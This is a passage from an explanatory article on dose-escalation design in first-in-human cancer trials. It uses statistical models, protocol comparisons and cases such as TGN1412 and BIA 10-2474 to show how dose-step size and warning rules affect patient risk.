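| Combined, $s = \sqrt{s_b^2+s_e^2}$ | 0.264 | 1.093 |

In a patient's first course, $D$ is zero. Each 40% step adds $\ln 1.4$, or 0.336, to the score, so at $n$ steps above the starting dose the formula becomes $\Phi(0.336\,(n-k)/s)$, where $k$ is the threshold from the table.

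At six steps above the starting dose, the chance that 9-aminocamptothecin causes moderate or worse toxicity is $\Phi(0.336 \times (6-6.4)/0.264) = \Phi(-0.51)$, or 31%. If the investigators then double the dose by taking two steps at once, the next patient's chance of grade 4 or worse toxicity is $\Phi(0.336 \times (8-7.27)/0.264) = \Phi(0.93)$, or 82%.

For chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide, the chance of a warning at twelve steps is nearly the same, at $\Phi(0.336 \times (12-13.7)/1.093) = \Phi(-0.52)$, or 30%. After a double step to fourteen steps, the chance of grade 4 or worse toxicity is $\Phi(0.336 \times (14-21.2)/1.093) = \Phi(-2.2)$, or 1.3%.

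| Drug and dose | Grade 2 or worse | Grade 3 or worse | Grade 4 or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-aminocamptothecin, 6 steps above the start | 31% | 13% | 5% |
| After one 40% step | 78% | 56% | 37% |
| After a double step | 98% | 92% | 82% |
| Chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide, 12 steps above the start | 30% | 3% | 0.2% |
| After one 40% step | 41% | 5% | 0.6% |
| After a double step | 54% | 9% | 1.3% |

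For 9-aminocamptothecin, even a single 40% step is dangerous, because the grade 4 dose is only 1.34 times the grade 2 dose, a gap of 0.87 steps. For chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide, the grade 4 dose is 12.5 times the grade 2 dose, a gap of 7.5 steps.

When chance is included, the condition $r \le H/W$ means only that serious harm at the next dose is no more likely than a warning at the current one. This follows from comparing the formula for grade 4 at dose $rd$ with the formula for grade 2 at dose $d$. If 30% of patients get a warning at the current dose and $r = H/W$, 30% will get serious harm at the next. Few investigators would accept that, so $r$ has to be well below $H/W$.

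How far below depends on the variation $s$. Suppose 30% of patients at the current dose have moderate or worse toxicity, and the investigators want at most a 5% risk of grade 4 or worse at the next. Since $\Phi(-0.52)$ is 30% and $\Phi(-1.64)$ is 5%, they need

$$\ln r \le \ln(H/W) - 1.12\,s.$$

This allows a step of up to 3.7-fold for chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide, but no increase for 9-aminocamptothecin, because its risk of grade 4 toxicity is already about 5%.

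The gap also explains much of what Simon and colleagues found when they simulated all 20 trials. In 12 trials, designs 2 and 4 produced at most one more patient with grade 4 toxicity than the conventional design. The three trials with the smallest estimated gaps (1.34, 1.40 and 1.44), including the trial of 9-aminocamptothecin, were the only ones where the increase exceeded three patients. Two more trials had gaps between 1.44 and two, so a doubling could have skipped the warning in five of the 20.

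### What one patient can miss

Moderate toxicity is a useful warning only if at least one patient in the trial has it. If a dose causes it in a share $q$ of patients, the probability that none of $n$ patients has it is $(1-q)^n$.

| True rate of moderate toxicity | One patient shows nothing | None of three | None of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 53% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 2% |

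Investigators would need nine patients at that dose to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case if the true rate is 30%. Both cohort sizes are far smaller, but the consequences of a missed warning depend on the gap. With chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide, a missed warning at twelve steps exposes the next patient to a 1.3% risk of grade 4 toxicity, and investigators get another chance to see a warning at that dose.

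With 9-aminocamptothecin, investigators may not get another chance. Suppose they raise the dose only if no patient at six steps has moderate or worse toxicity. The table shows the probability that they both raise the dose and then see toxicity of grade 4 or worse in the first patient at the new dose.

| | One patient at the lower dose | Three patients at the lower dose |
|---|---|---|
| Double step | 57% | 28% |
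| One 40% step | 25% | 12% |

For this drug, halving the step on the logarithmic scale reduces the risk slightly more than tripling the number of patients does, and doing both still leaves a risk of about one in eight.

### Differences between patients

The simple condition protects a patient whose own dose is raised. But in a first-in-human trial, each new dose usually goes to a new patient, who may be more sensitive than the previous one. If she reacts at a dose $x$ times lower than the last patient did, a step of $r$ is effectively a step of $rx$ for her, so the condition becomes $rx \le H/W$.

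With chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide, a patient one standard deviation more sensitive than average is 3.5 times as sensitive as a patient one standard deviation less sensitive than average. If the less sensitive patient is treated first and the more sensitive one then gets double the dose, the step acts like a sevenfold increase, which is still within the gap of 12.5. Patients vary much less with 9-aminocamptothecin, and the same factor is 1.6. But a 40% step between two such patients acts like a 2.3-fold increase, well beyond the gap of 1.34.

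A dose step can be too large even for a patient who tolerated the previous dose. In the model, a patient who has completed a course of 9-aminocamptothecin at six steps with at most mild toxicity still has about a 75% chance of grade 4 or worse toxicity if the investigators then double her dose. The chance for a new patient is only slightly higher, at 82%.

Investigators can also infer less from past tolerance when the same patient varies a lot between courses. Norris (2025) bases the designs in *Dose-Escalation Trial Protocols that Extend Naturally to Admit Titration* on the premise that a patient who has toxicity at one dose would also have it at any higher dose. In Simon's model this is true within a single course but not from one course to the next. For example, patient 4 in the simulated trial reacted to level 9 only once.

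Dancey and colleagues used the fitted curves for chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide to estimate how giving everyone the same dose would affect sensitive patients. At level 16 or 17, the risk of a DLT is below 30% for a typical patient, but 40–60% for someone more sensitive than about five patients in six. The researchers are still optimistic about large early steps with this drug, because the curves for grade 2 and grade 3 toxicity are about four dose levels apart, both for the population and for an individual.

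A second model relates step size directly to deaths in 3+3 trials. Norris (2020), in *What Were They Thinking?*, assumes that each patient has a fixed threshold dose for each grade of toxicity, and that each threshold is a constant multiple of the one for the grade below. He finds that the probability of a fatal toxicity stays below 10% in trials with four to six dose levels if the range of doses includes the median patient's MTD and the step is smaller than that multiple but larger than the spread between patients (one standard deviation, expressed as a ratio).

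The lower limit on the step ensures that the variation between patients is smaller than the gap between toxicity grades. It also preserves information, because when steps are much smaller than the spread between patients, differences between the patients who happen to take two doses hide the difference between the doses. Similarly, Simon and colleagues chose 40% steps because patients vary so much that investigators can seldom determine the dose for a given effect more precisely than that.

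Under Norris's rule, doubling the dose is acceptable only if the doses that cause adjacent toxicity grades are more than twofold apart. For chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide, the estimated ratios are 4.7 between grades 2 and 3 and 2.7 between grades 3 and 4, and the spread between patients is 1.9, so doubling is just barely acceptable. But Norris's model leaves out variation between courses, which was larger than the variation between patients in that trial. For 9-aminocamptothecin, the ratios are 1.18 and 1.14 and the spread is 1.27, so no step size meets both conditions.

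### A death after threefold steps

In *Retrospective analysis of a fatal dose-finding trial*, Norris (2020) applied similar reasoning to AFM11, a drug that directs T cells against leukaemia cells. The trial began with an accelerated phase and then used the 3+3 rule. The target doses were 2, 6, 20, 60, 180 and 400 nanograms per kilogram a week, so most steps were about threefold. Patients received a third of the target dose in their first week. Of the 17 patients, one had moderate toxicity at 2 nanograms, and another had none at 400. A patient in the last cohort died during the first week, on 130 nanograms.

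Norris estimated that the dose for each grade of toxicity was about 1.33 times the dose for the grade below (95% interval 1.17 to 1.54). Death (grade 5) is three grades above moderate toxicity (grade 2), so a fatal dose would be about 2.3 times the dose that first causes moderate toxicity. A threefold step could therefore take a patient from a dose that causes no moderate toxicity to a fatal one. At the upper end of the 95% interval, a fatal dose would be 3.6 times the dose that first causes moderate toxicity, and a threefold step from below that dose would not be fatal. Using only the data from the first five cohorts, Norris calculated that each patient in the sixth had more than a 16% risk of a fatal reaction even at the starting dose.

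The size of the step is only one possible explanation. Four of the five patients in the previous cohort had taken 180 nanograms without toxicity, but they had first spent a week on 60, whereas the patient who died started on 130. The starting dose had therefore risen 2.2-fold, and the earlier patients may have tolerated 180 partly because the first week had prepared them. Norris's model leaves out time, which he says may be his most consequential assumption. He also assumes that adjacent grades are equally far apart and that the ratio is almost the same in every patient, which 17 patients are too few to test.

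### Toxicity that builds up

When earlier doses still add to toxicity, a patient's effective dose rises faster than the prescribed one. In one trial of pyrazine diazohydroxide, Simon and colleagues estimated $a$ at 0.56, meaning that 56% of the total of a patient's earlier doses added to the current one. A patient who takes 1 unit in the first course and 2 in the second has an effective dose of 2 + 0.56 × 1 = 2.56 in the second, so the doubling acts like a 2.56-fold step. A 40% increase acts like a 1.96-fold step, nearly a doubling. If the dose stays at 1 unit, the effective dose still reaches 2.12 by the third course.

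New patients have no earlier doses, so their first courses give no warning of this, and intrapatient escalation makes it worse.

Only three of the 20 trials showed substantial cumulative toxicity, and the schedule seems to have mattered as much as the drug. Two of the three gave pyrazine diazohydroxide in single doses every three weeks. The investigators later spaced these doses further apart because patients' bone marrow recovered slowly. Another trial of that drug gave it on five consecutive days every four to six weeks, and its estimate of $a$ was close to zero. The third trial with substantial cumulative toxicity gave flavone acetic acid weekly, while four trials of that drug on other schedules showed no such effect. An estimate of $a$ from one schedule may therefore not apply to another.

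### How far to trust the estimates

The calculations above treat the model's values as known, but investigators have to estimate them from a few dozen patients. Simon and colleagues tested the accuracy of such estimates by fitting the model to their simulated trial, for which they knew the true values. They estimated the distance between the thresholds for grade 2 and grade 3 toxicity at 4.1 steps, close to the true 4.6, but the 90% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 7.0, so the grade 3 threshold could be anywhere from 1.5 to 10.5 times the grade 2 dose. They estimated the distance between grades 3 and 4 at 1.4 steps, about half the true 2.9. That interval ran from 0 to 2.9, so even after 26 patients the researchers could not rule out that grade 3 and grade 4 toxicity begin at the same dose.

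Seven of the 20 real trials had no patient with grade 4 toxicity. For these the model sets the grade 4 threshold very high by default, so the threshold is not evidence of how safe the drug would be at higher doses. The estimates also depend on doctors' judgments about whether the drug or the illness caused a symptom. Simon and colleagues suspect that misjudgments account for some of the larger values of $s_e$.

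The estimated risk of a dose step can differ widely between two trials of the same drug. The second trial of chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide, 88-114, had estimated thresholds at 17.3, 19.9 and 21.5 steps. From the dose at which 30% of patients have moderate or worse toxicity, a double step in that trial carries a 13% risk of grade 4 or worse toxicity, ten times the figure from the first trial. The largest step that keeps this risk at or below 5% is an increase of about 3%, compared with a 3.7-fold step in the first trial. For 9-aminocamptothecin, the risk after a double step is 41% in the second trial, 92-186, and 82% in the first. Some of these differences may come from different schedules or patients, and some from chance.

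The two drugs rank the same in both pairs of trials, but the size of the risk differs between the pairs. Investigators also get these estimates only after patients have had toxic reactions, so they must choose the first steps from animal results and experience with related drugs.

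## Which warning should end the fast phase

Investigators write the switch rule before the first patient starts, when they can only guess how far apart the doses that cause warning signs and harm will be. If any symptom triggers the switch, the accelerated phase will often end at a harmless dose, and the trial may need almost as many patients as a conventional one. But if the rule requires clear evidence, the investigators may double the dose one more time than is safe.

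### Which events count

Protocols normally end the accelerated phase at the first dose-limiting toxicity. If that is the only trigger, as in Storer's design, a patient must suffer serious toxicity before the phase ends, so most investigators add a milder trigger, usually a grade 2 side effect. It can be hard to tell whether the drug caused a grade 2 side effect, because people with advanced cancer often already have moderate nausea, fatigue or anaemia, and many take other medicines with side effects.

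Protocols differ in how they treat side effects of uncertain cause. Konings, de Jonge and colleagues (2010), in *Phase I and pharmacological study of the broad-spectrum tyrosine kinase inhibitor JNJ-26483327*, tested an oral drug that blocks several enzymes involved in tumour growth, and counted a grade 2 toxicity only if they considered it drug-related. Jung, Schlenk and colleagues (2024), in *Protocol of a first-in-human clinical trial to evaluate the safety*, describe a trial of the antibody CC-3 that counts every side effect of grade 2 or worse unless the disease or another outside cause is unequivocally responsible. Moderate fatigue that could come from either the drug or the tumour would end the accelerated phase under the CC-3 rule, but not necessarily under the other. However, the CC-3 protocol is not quite consistent, because elsewhere it refers only to side effects induced by CC-3.

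Investigators can also reduce the doubt by choosing who enters the trial. Jung and colleagues exclude people who still have grade 2 or worse toxicity from earlier cancer treatment, apart from hair loss and nerve damage. *Ixazomib in combination with carboplatin in pretreated women* (Rinnerthaler, Gampenrieder and colleagues, 2018) describes a breast cancer trial that admits patients with grade 2 nerve damage if it causes no pain. But the trial defines moderate toxicity to include any grade 2 side effect outside the blood, except hair loss. Such a patient's nerve damage would therefore count as a warning before her first dose, unless the doctors compare each patient with her own condition at the start.

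Moderate toxicity does not always mean grade 2. In the ixazomib trial, a grade 3 fall in blood counts is usually only moderate, presumably because doctors expect carboplatin to suppress the bone marrow, but painful grade 2 nerve damage is a DLT.

An event can also end the accelerated phase without counting as a dose-limiting toxicity. Jung and colleagues do not count severe cytokine release syndrome as one if it lasts less than 48 hours, but they would still switch to cohorts of three because it is worse than grade 2.

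The trigger could also be the level of drug in the blood. Simon and colleagues suggested that where patients absorb or clear a drug very differently, investigators could apply their designs to exposure instead of dose. The JNJ-26483327 trial shows how blood levels can mislead. After the first dose, peak levels averaged nearly 4 micrograms per millilitre in patients who took 1,200 mg twice a day as a liquid, but only about 2 in those who took 1,500 or 2,100 mg in capsules. Two of the four patients on 2,100 mg nevertheless had DLTs, both involving severe loss of appetite, so investigators relying on blood levels alone would have missed the problem. The capsules may have been as much the cause as the drug, since these patients had to swallow seven of them twice a day and all found it difficult.

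The last option is to end the accelerated phase at a preset dose, whether or not patients have had side effects. Jung and colleagues chose 800 micrograms, a fifth of their planned maximum, which they based on the dose that eradicated tumours in mice. *First-in-human phase Ia study of the PI3Kα inhibitor CYH33* limited the accelerated phase to two preset doses, 1 mg and 5 mg, before moving to a statistical design. Of these triggers, only a dose limit works for a drug that causes serious harm without first causing moderate toxicity. It helps only if investigators set it below the harmful range, which they must judge mainly from animal data.

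### One warning or two

Simon and colleagues waited for the second grade 2 toxicity because doctors often can't tell whether the drug caused the first. According to Dancey and colleagues, Simon's team counted only toxicity that the treating doctor attributed to the drug. That rule already excluded toxicity that obviously had another cause, so waiting for a second event guards against the remaining cases in which the doctor wrongly attributed toxicity to the drug.

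A simple calculation shows how much protection this gives. Suppose that in each patient's first course there is a probability $u$ that the doctor blames the drug for a moderate symptom it did not cause. Among $n$ patients, the probability of at least one such false alarm is $1-(1-u)^n$. The probability of at least two is

$$1-(1-u)^n-nu(1-u)^{n-1}.$$

The table applies these formulas to a trial that needs seven doublings to reach the MTD and so treats one patient at each of the seven lower doses.

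| False alarms per patient, $u$ | Trials that switch too early if one warning is enough | Trials that switch too early if two are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 4% |
| 10% | 52% | 15% |
| 20% | 79% | 42% |

Waiting for a second warning is risky because the first may be real. If it is, the investigators double the dose at least once more, so a doubling is safe under this rule only if the gap between warning and harm is at least fourfold. The consequences vary widely between the two drugs from the previous section. At six steps above the starting dose of 9-aminocamptothecin, investigators who need only one warning have a 57% chance of doubling the dose and then seeing grade 4 or worse toxicity in the next patient. If they ignore a first moderate toxicity, the chance rises to 72%. Doubling the dose of this drug is too dangerous under either rule. At twelve steps above the starting dose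 of chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide, waiting adds almost no risk, raising the chance from 0.9% to 1.3%.

Rinnerthaler and colleagues wait even longer, until a DLT or three moderate toxicities in the first cycle. The risk is limited because doctors had already used both drugs in patients and the trial has only four dose levels. Each step raises just one of the drugs, by a quarter or a third. The accelerated phase also ends automatically at level 4, so at most three patients are treated alone at a dose. When determining the MTD, the investigators count three moderate toxicities in one patient as a DLT, whereas an ordinary 3+3 rule counts a patient with several moderate side effects the same as one with none.

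Software for the Bayesian optimal interval (BOIN) design also offers Simon's two-warning rule. In this design, investigators raise, repeat or lower the dose depending on whether the share of patients with a DLT is below, within or above preset limits. *Accelerated Titration*, a help page from the American cancer centre MD Anderson, describes an option to treat one patient per dose until the first DLT, the second grade 2 toxicity or a dose level that the user chooses. If toxicity ends this phase, the investigators add patients at the current dose to complete the cohort, as Simon's team did. If the trial reaches the chosen level without either event, and that level is not the highest, they start a full cohort at the next level up, so only one patient receives the chosen dose.

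MD Anderson recommends the option for trials with many dose levels, for example more than six, when investigators believe the low doses are safe. If that belief is wrong, the option slightly increases the chance of overdosing patients. The software moves up one listed level at a time, so the option reduces the number of patients needed, but it reduces the number of steps only if the investigators space the early levels widely.

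### Whether later courses count

Unlike design 3, design 4 counts later courses, which gives investigators more chances to notice a real warning. If a dose causes moderate toxicity in 30% of courses, and the courses are independent, investigators have a 66% chance of seeing it at least once when three patients are taking that dose, compared with 30% when only one is.

More courses also mean more false alarms. In the trial with seven single patients, if each stays for up to three courses, the group will have had 18 courses by the time the seventh patient finishes a first course. With a 10% risk of a false alarm in each course, the chance of at least two false alarms is 55%, compared with 15% if only first courses count. In this example, counting every course cancels the benefit of waiting for a second warning.

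Simon's simulations suggest that the trade is still worthwhile. On average, design 4 needed only half a patient more per trial than design 3, and about one fewer patient had grade 4 toxicity. The simulations include false alarms only to the extent that doctors made such mistakes in the 20 original trials. A trial with looser attribution rules, such as the CC-3 trial, might lose more time.

Many investigators, including Konings and colleagues and Rinnerthaler and colleagues, nevertheless count only the first course. Konings and colleagues also prohibited intrapatient escalation, so later courses in their trial could reveal delayed toxicity but gave no information about higher doses.

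### How long to watch each patient

Investigators usually watch a new patient for one course before they raise the dose. When patients take a drug continuously, a course is only a convenient unit of time, and Dancey and colleagues give the usual observation period as four to eight weeks. Konings and colleagues chose 28 days, with weekly check-ups, and Jung and colleagues chose 21 days for CC-3.

A warning that appears after the observation period comes too late to protect patients who have already started on higher doses. If the investigators spend $T$ days on each dose level and a side effect appears $t$ days after the first dose, they have already raised the dose $t/T$ times, rounded down. Suppose a patient develops moderate toxicity on day 50. If the investigators double the dose every 21 days, new patients have already started on days 21 and 42, and the second is taking four times the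 first patient's dose. With 28 days per level, only one new patient has started, on twice the dose.

Late warnings matter even under design 4, which counts them when they appear, because investigators cannot undo the doses they have given in the meantime. Waiting an extra week at each level adds seven weeks to a trial with seven single-patient levels, so a longer observation period makes most sense when animal studies or related drugs suggest that toxicity appears late.

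To protect against sudden reactions, Jung and colleagues leave 72 hours between CC-3 patients at the same dose and keep each patient in hospital for at least 48 hours after the first infusion. The 21-day period is meant to catch slower reactions.

### The FDA's conditions for one trial

In June 2012, the FDA reviewed the protocol for a first trial of OVI-117, a drug for advanced solid tumours. The investigators had planned to use escalation with overdose control (EWOC), in which a statistical model chooses each patient's dose so that the estimated probability of exceeding the MTD is 25%. They would have treated 30 patients at doses anywhere between 130 and 3,500 milligrams per square metre. Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues (2015), in *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration*, report that the FDA rejected this plan and required an accelerated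 titration design instead. They quote its conditions:

- State in advance how much drug patients will receive at each dose level.
- Treat one patient per level only until the first grade 2 side effect that is "at least possibly related" to the drug.
- From then on, treat at least three patients per level, including the level where that side effect occurred.
- Never raise the dose by more than 100%, nor by more than 50% after the first grade 2 toxicity.
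- Do not raise the dose if a third or more of the patients at a level have DLTs, even if the model recommends it.

These conditions are stricter than Simon's design 3 about when to switch, because a single moderate toxicity triggers the switch and doctors must count doubtful cases. They are slightly looser after the switch, allowing steps of 50% instead of 40%. The DEBIO1143 trial described earlier followed much the same pattern.

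Rogatko and colleagues object that the FDA had approved several EWOC trials, some with one patient per dose, and that they had supported their plan with peer-reviewed research. They argue that rule-based designs of this kind persist out of habit, and that regulators should not expose cancer patients to a design that performs worse in simulations. Some of them developed EWOC, and their paper gives only their side of the exchange.

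Their argument is mainly about how well a trial finds the MTD, and it doesn't settle whether one moderate toxicity should slow the trial down. Basic EWOC uses only DLTs, so it treats a patient with grade 2 toxicity the same as one with no toxicity. The FDA's rule takes grade 2 toxicity into account. The researchers have also developed a version of EWOC that does too, which suggests that a regulator could ask a trial to respond to early warnings without asking it to give up the statistical model.

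The FDA imposed these conditions on one protocol, not as a general standard. According to FDA slides on the review process, the agency has 30 days to examine a new application. It can let the trial proceed, sometimes with conditions, or place it on hold. Under a partial hold, investigators can go up to a certain point before they have to consult the agency again. General guidance has less force. In its document on choosing doses for cancer drugs, the FDA says its guidances are recommendations unless they cite a legal requirement. The European Medicines Agency, in its guideline on early trials, asks investigators to state their own limit on dose increases.

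### How large the steps should be after the switch

The protocols differ as much in what follows the accelerated phase as in what ends it. A first DLT also ends the phase in every case in the table except the quoted FDA conditions, which mention only grade 2 side effects.

| Trial or design | Moderate toxicity that ends the accelerated phase | Dose that ends it | Step after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
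| Simon's design 3 | Second grade 2, first courses only | None | 40% |
| Simon's design 4 | Second grade 2, any course | None | 40% |
| FDA conditions for OVI-117 | First grade 2 possibly related to the drug | None | Up to 50% |
| JNJ-26483327 | First drug-related grade 2, first course only | None | 20–100% |
| CC-3 | First grade 2 not clearly due to another cause | 800 micrograms | Up to 100% |
| Ixazomib with carboplatin | Third moderate toxicity, first course only | Level 4 of 4 | 25–33% in one of the two drugs, or none if the switch comes at level 4 |
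| BOIN software option | Second grade 2 | Chosen by the user | Next listed level |

Simon and colleagues chose 40% steps partly because investigators already knew the 33% steps at the end of the modified Fibonacci series. Dancey and colleagues found that many trials used later steps of 15–30%, a few used 50–67%, and a few returned to the Fibonacci series.

Smaller steps reduce risk most when toxicity rises steeply with dose. At a dose of 9-aminocamptothecin that causes moderate or worse toxicity in 31% of patients, the next patient's risk of grade 4 or worse toxicity is 47% after a 50% increase, 37% after a 40% increase and 18% after a 20% increase. For chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide at the equivalent dose, the risk stays below 1% after any of these increases, so smaller steps would mostly add patients and time.

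How many patients they add depends on when the accelerated phase ends. The next table gives the number of patients who receive doses below the MTD, assuming that the MTD is 79 times the starting dose, as in the simulated trial of 26 patients, and that nobody has a DLT at those lower doses.

| Step after the switch | Switch at twice the starting dose | Switch at 29 times the starting dose |
|---|---|---|
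| 20% | 64 | 23 |
| 40% | 34 | 14 |
| 50% | 31 | 14 |
| 100% | 19 | 11 |

With 40% steps, three-week courses and patients entering a week apart, the early switch also means that investigators reach the MTD after about 60 weeks instead of 32. A false alarm at a low dose therefore slows the trial considerably, and cautious steps afterwards slow it further.

Switching too late affects fewer people than switching too early, but can harm them much more. If the dose that triggers the switch is already above the MTD, filling the cohort exposes three people to it instead of one, unless a safety committee intervenes, as it did in the rogocekib trial.

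In the JNJ-26483327 trial, switching early was probably the right choice. The investigators treated one patient each at 100, 200 and 400 mg and three at 800 mg, so the first warning presumably came at 800 mg. They then went to 1,200, 1,500 and 2,100 mg, found 2,100 mg intolerable and recommended 1,500 mg. If they had ignored the first warning and doubled again, the next patient would have received 1,600 mg, close to the recommended dose. If that patient had tolerated it, the one after would have received 3,200 mg, more than twice the recommended dose. Switching at the first warning avoided that risk and required only a few extra patients at 800 and 1,200 mg.

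Jung and colleagues worked out two ways the CC-3 trial could go. In the conservative one, a warning at the third dose ends the accelerated phase, every dose increase is 50%, and the investigators need 63 patients to reach 4,000 micrograms. In the faster one, they double the dose almost all the way, switch only at the 800-microgram limit, and need 19 patients. Much of the difference comes from cohort size, because the conservative example has six patients in every cohort after the switch, while the faster one has three in all but the last. If both used the smaller cohorts, the totals would be 36 and 19, so an early warning and smaller steps would nearly double the size of the trial instead of more than tripling it.

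## Which drugs suit large early steps

Investigators have to choose the first dose steps based on animal results and experience with related drugs. After reviewing 36 accelerated trials, Dancey and colleagues listed properties that make a drug suitable or unsuitable for single-patient cohorts and doubled doses. They mainly explained why steep toxicity and variation between patients matter. The other reasons in this table follow from how the design works.

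| Property of the drug | Large early steps? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It belongs to a widely studied chemical class | Yes | Investigators know which side effects to look for and roughly how they develop |
| Blood levels should differ little between patients | Yes | One patient's experience is a fair guide to the next patient's |
| Side effects are unlikely to be severe or irreversible, and doctors can monitor and treat them | Yes | A patient who receives too much can recover, and doctors can see trouble before the next step |
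| The starting dose is very low because animal species disagree | Yes | There are probably many harmless doses to pass, so doubling saves the most patients |
| Toxicity rises steeply with dose | No | A small increase can take a patient from minimal to severe toxicity |
| Animals suffered severe, irreversible or fatal organ damage | No | Stopping the drug does not undo the harm |
| Animals died and nobody knows why | No | Investigators don't know which warning would come first, if any |
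| Drug levels, or the doses that have an effect, vary widely | No | One patient may tolerate a dose that would harm the next |

If patients vary widely, Dancey and colleagues recommend treating more patients at each dose, and the steps can stay large if toxicity rises gradually. If toxicity rises steeply or is irreversible, they recommend smaller steps. They also recommend larger cohorts when a trial's main purpose is to measure blood levels or a biological effect, because these differ between patients.

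One bad property can outweigh several good ones, so counting the favourable and unfavourable answers would be misleading. For example, 9-aminocamptothecin is related to an approved drug, irinotecan, and its damage to bone marrow is usually reversible, but its toxicity rises too steeply with dose to allow doubling.

When the starting dose is low because species differ in their sensitivity to the drug, doubling is more useful, but investigators are also less sure when to stop. Suppose one species has severe toxicity at 60 milligrams per square metre and another at 600, and the investigators start at 6. Six doublings are harmless if people resemble the second species, but if they resemble the first, the fourth doubling takes a patient to 96, well into the toxic range.

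Doctors can catch a side effect only if it appears while they are monitoring the patient. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) describes the case of fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug. In a pilot study, 43 patients took it for two or four weeks, and an initial examination found no liver damage. In the 13th week of a later trial, one patient suddenly developed liver toxicity. The investigators stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients developed severe liver damage. Five of them died, and the other two survived only because they received transplants.

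Dancey and colleagues' list is expert judgement, and nobody has tested it by running accelerated trials of unsuitable drugs. In the 36 trials they reviewed, investigators mostly chose drugs from familiar classes, or biological products with little risk of severe and irreversible organ damage. Two disastrous trials outside cancer care suggest what the list can miss. Neither used accelerated titration, but each contradicted an assumption the method depends on.

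### TGN1412: a harmful first dose

TGN1412 is an antibody that binds to CD28, a receptor on T cells, and activates the cells without the other signal they normally need. The German company TeGenero hoped to use it against autoimmune diseases and a cancer of the immune system. On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men became the first people to receive it, at a private trial unit on the site of a London hospital. Two others received a placebo.

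*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that the six men each received 0.1 milligrams of the antibody per kilogram of body weight, in infusions started ten minutes apart. Five had a severe headache within 50 to 90 minutes, and all six had back pain within 95 minutes. Their blood pressure fell after about four hours. By 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys, because their T cells had released large amounts of cytokines (the immune system's signalling molecules). All six survived, though two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

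The dose had looked very cautious because monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram, 500 times as much. Laboratory tests on human blood had not revealed the danger either. According to *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells to Low-Dose CD28 Superagonist*, T cells respond to TGN1412 only after contact with other cells in the body's tissues, so T cells taken from the bloodstream do not react.

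A calculation based on the drug's target would have given a different picture. A British expert group later estimated that 0.1 milligrams per kilogram occupied 86–91% of the CD28 receptors. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* gives a lower figure of about 45–80%, based on laboratory measurements. For drugs that stimulate an important body system, companies commonly start at a dose that occupies no more than 10% of the receptors. If binding follows the simplest law, the occupied share at dose $d$ is

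$$\frac{d}{d+K},$$

where $K$ is the dose that occupies half the receptors. At 90% occupancy, $d$ is $9K$, and at 10% it is $K/9$, or 81 times lower. Across the two ranges of estimates, a 10% start would have been between 7 and 90 times lower than the dose the men received. Investigators would have needed three to seven doublings to reach that dose, with a chance to see a milder reaction on the way.

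Every escalation design assumes that the first dose is below the harmful range. If it isn't, the size of the later steps is irrelevant. An accelerated design would still have been safer than the actual trial, because it would have given the first dose to fewer people.

TGN1412 fits the checklist only in part. The antibody was the first of a new class, which counts against large steps. In its favor, it was a biological product that caused little toxicity in animals, like one of Dancey and colleagues' examples of a suitable drug. But their example refers to products that block a receptor, whereas TGN1412 activates T cells. A blocking drug can at most switch its target off, while a drug that activates T cells can start a chain reaction, because the cytokines from those cells activate others. Low toxicity in animals is a good reason for large steps only if the animals' cells respond to the drug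 as human cells do.

The British regulator concluded that the trial staff had followed the protocol, given the correct dose and used an uncontaminated product, according to the BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*. The protocol itself was the problem. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) found that TeGenero had foreseen a possible cytokine release but considered the risk low. Neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee had questioned the plan to treat eight volunteers within two hours.

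### BIA 10-2474: harm on the fifth day

BIA 10-2474 is a tablet from the Portuguese company Bial that blocks fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH), an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like molecules. Researchers hoped that blocking it would relieve pain. The drug's first trial in people took place in Rennes, France, in healthy volunteers.

In the first part, each volunteer took a single dose. A chronology from the French medicines regulator, ANSM (2016), lists doses of 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 100 mg between August and October 2015, with one to two weeks between groups. In a later part, volunteers took 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 mg every day for ten days. *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase* (2016) reports that 84 volunteers had by then taken part without a severe side effect, though some may have had mild or moderate ones.

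The next group was to take 50 mg a day. CenterWatch's *Disclosures bring continued focus to Bial trial* reports that six men started on the drug and two on placebo on 6 January 2016. On the evening of the fifth day, one of the men on the drug went to hospital with stroke-like symptoms, and by the next morning he was in a coma. The other five had a sixth dose that day, and by 13 January all of them were in hospital too, one as a precaution. One man died and four suffered brain damage, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts blame 'toxic' drug for deadly French medical trial* (2016).

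Accumulation may explain why doses of 50 mg caused such harm when other volunteers had taken 100 mg at once without a severe reaction. The table applies Simon's formula for the effective dose, in which a fraction $a$ of earlier doses still counts, to the Rennes volunteers, with days in place of courses.

| Volunteers | $a = 0$ | $a = 0.25$ | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single dose of 100 mg | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
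| 20 mg a day, on day 10 | 20 | 65 | 110 | 200 |
| 50 mg a day, on day 5 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 |

If more than a quarter of the earlier doses still counted, then by the fifth day the men on 50 mg had a higher effective dose than anyone before them. The model fits the timing but does not prove the cause. Blood levels that rose faster than the dose could have had a similar effect, which also concerned the scientific committee that ANSM appointed. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essai de Rennes, l'ANSM confirme la toxicité inexpliquée de la molécule* quotes the committee's finding that the groups followed one another too quickly for investigators to adjust the dose to early signs of such a rise. The investigators would have had to base any adjustment on results from the 20 mg group, and they had originally planned to go on to 100 mg a day.

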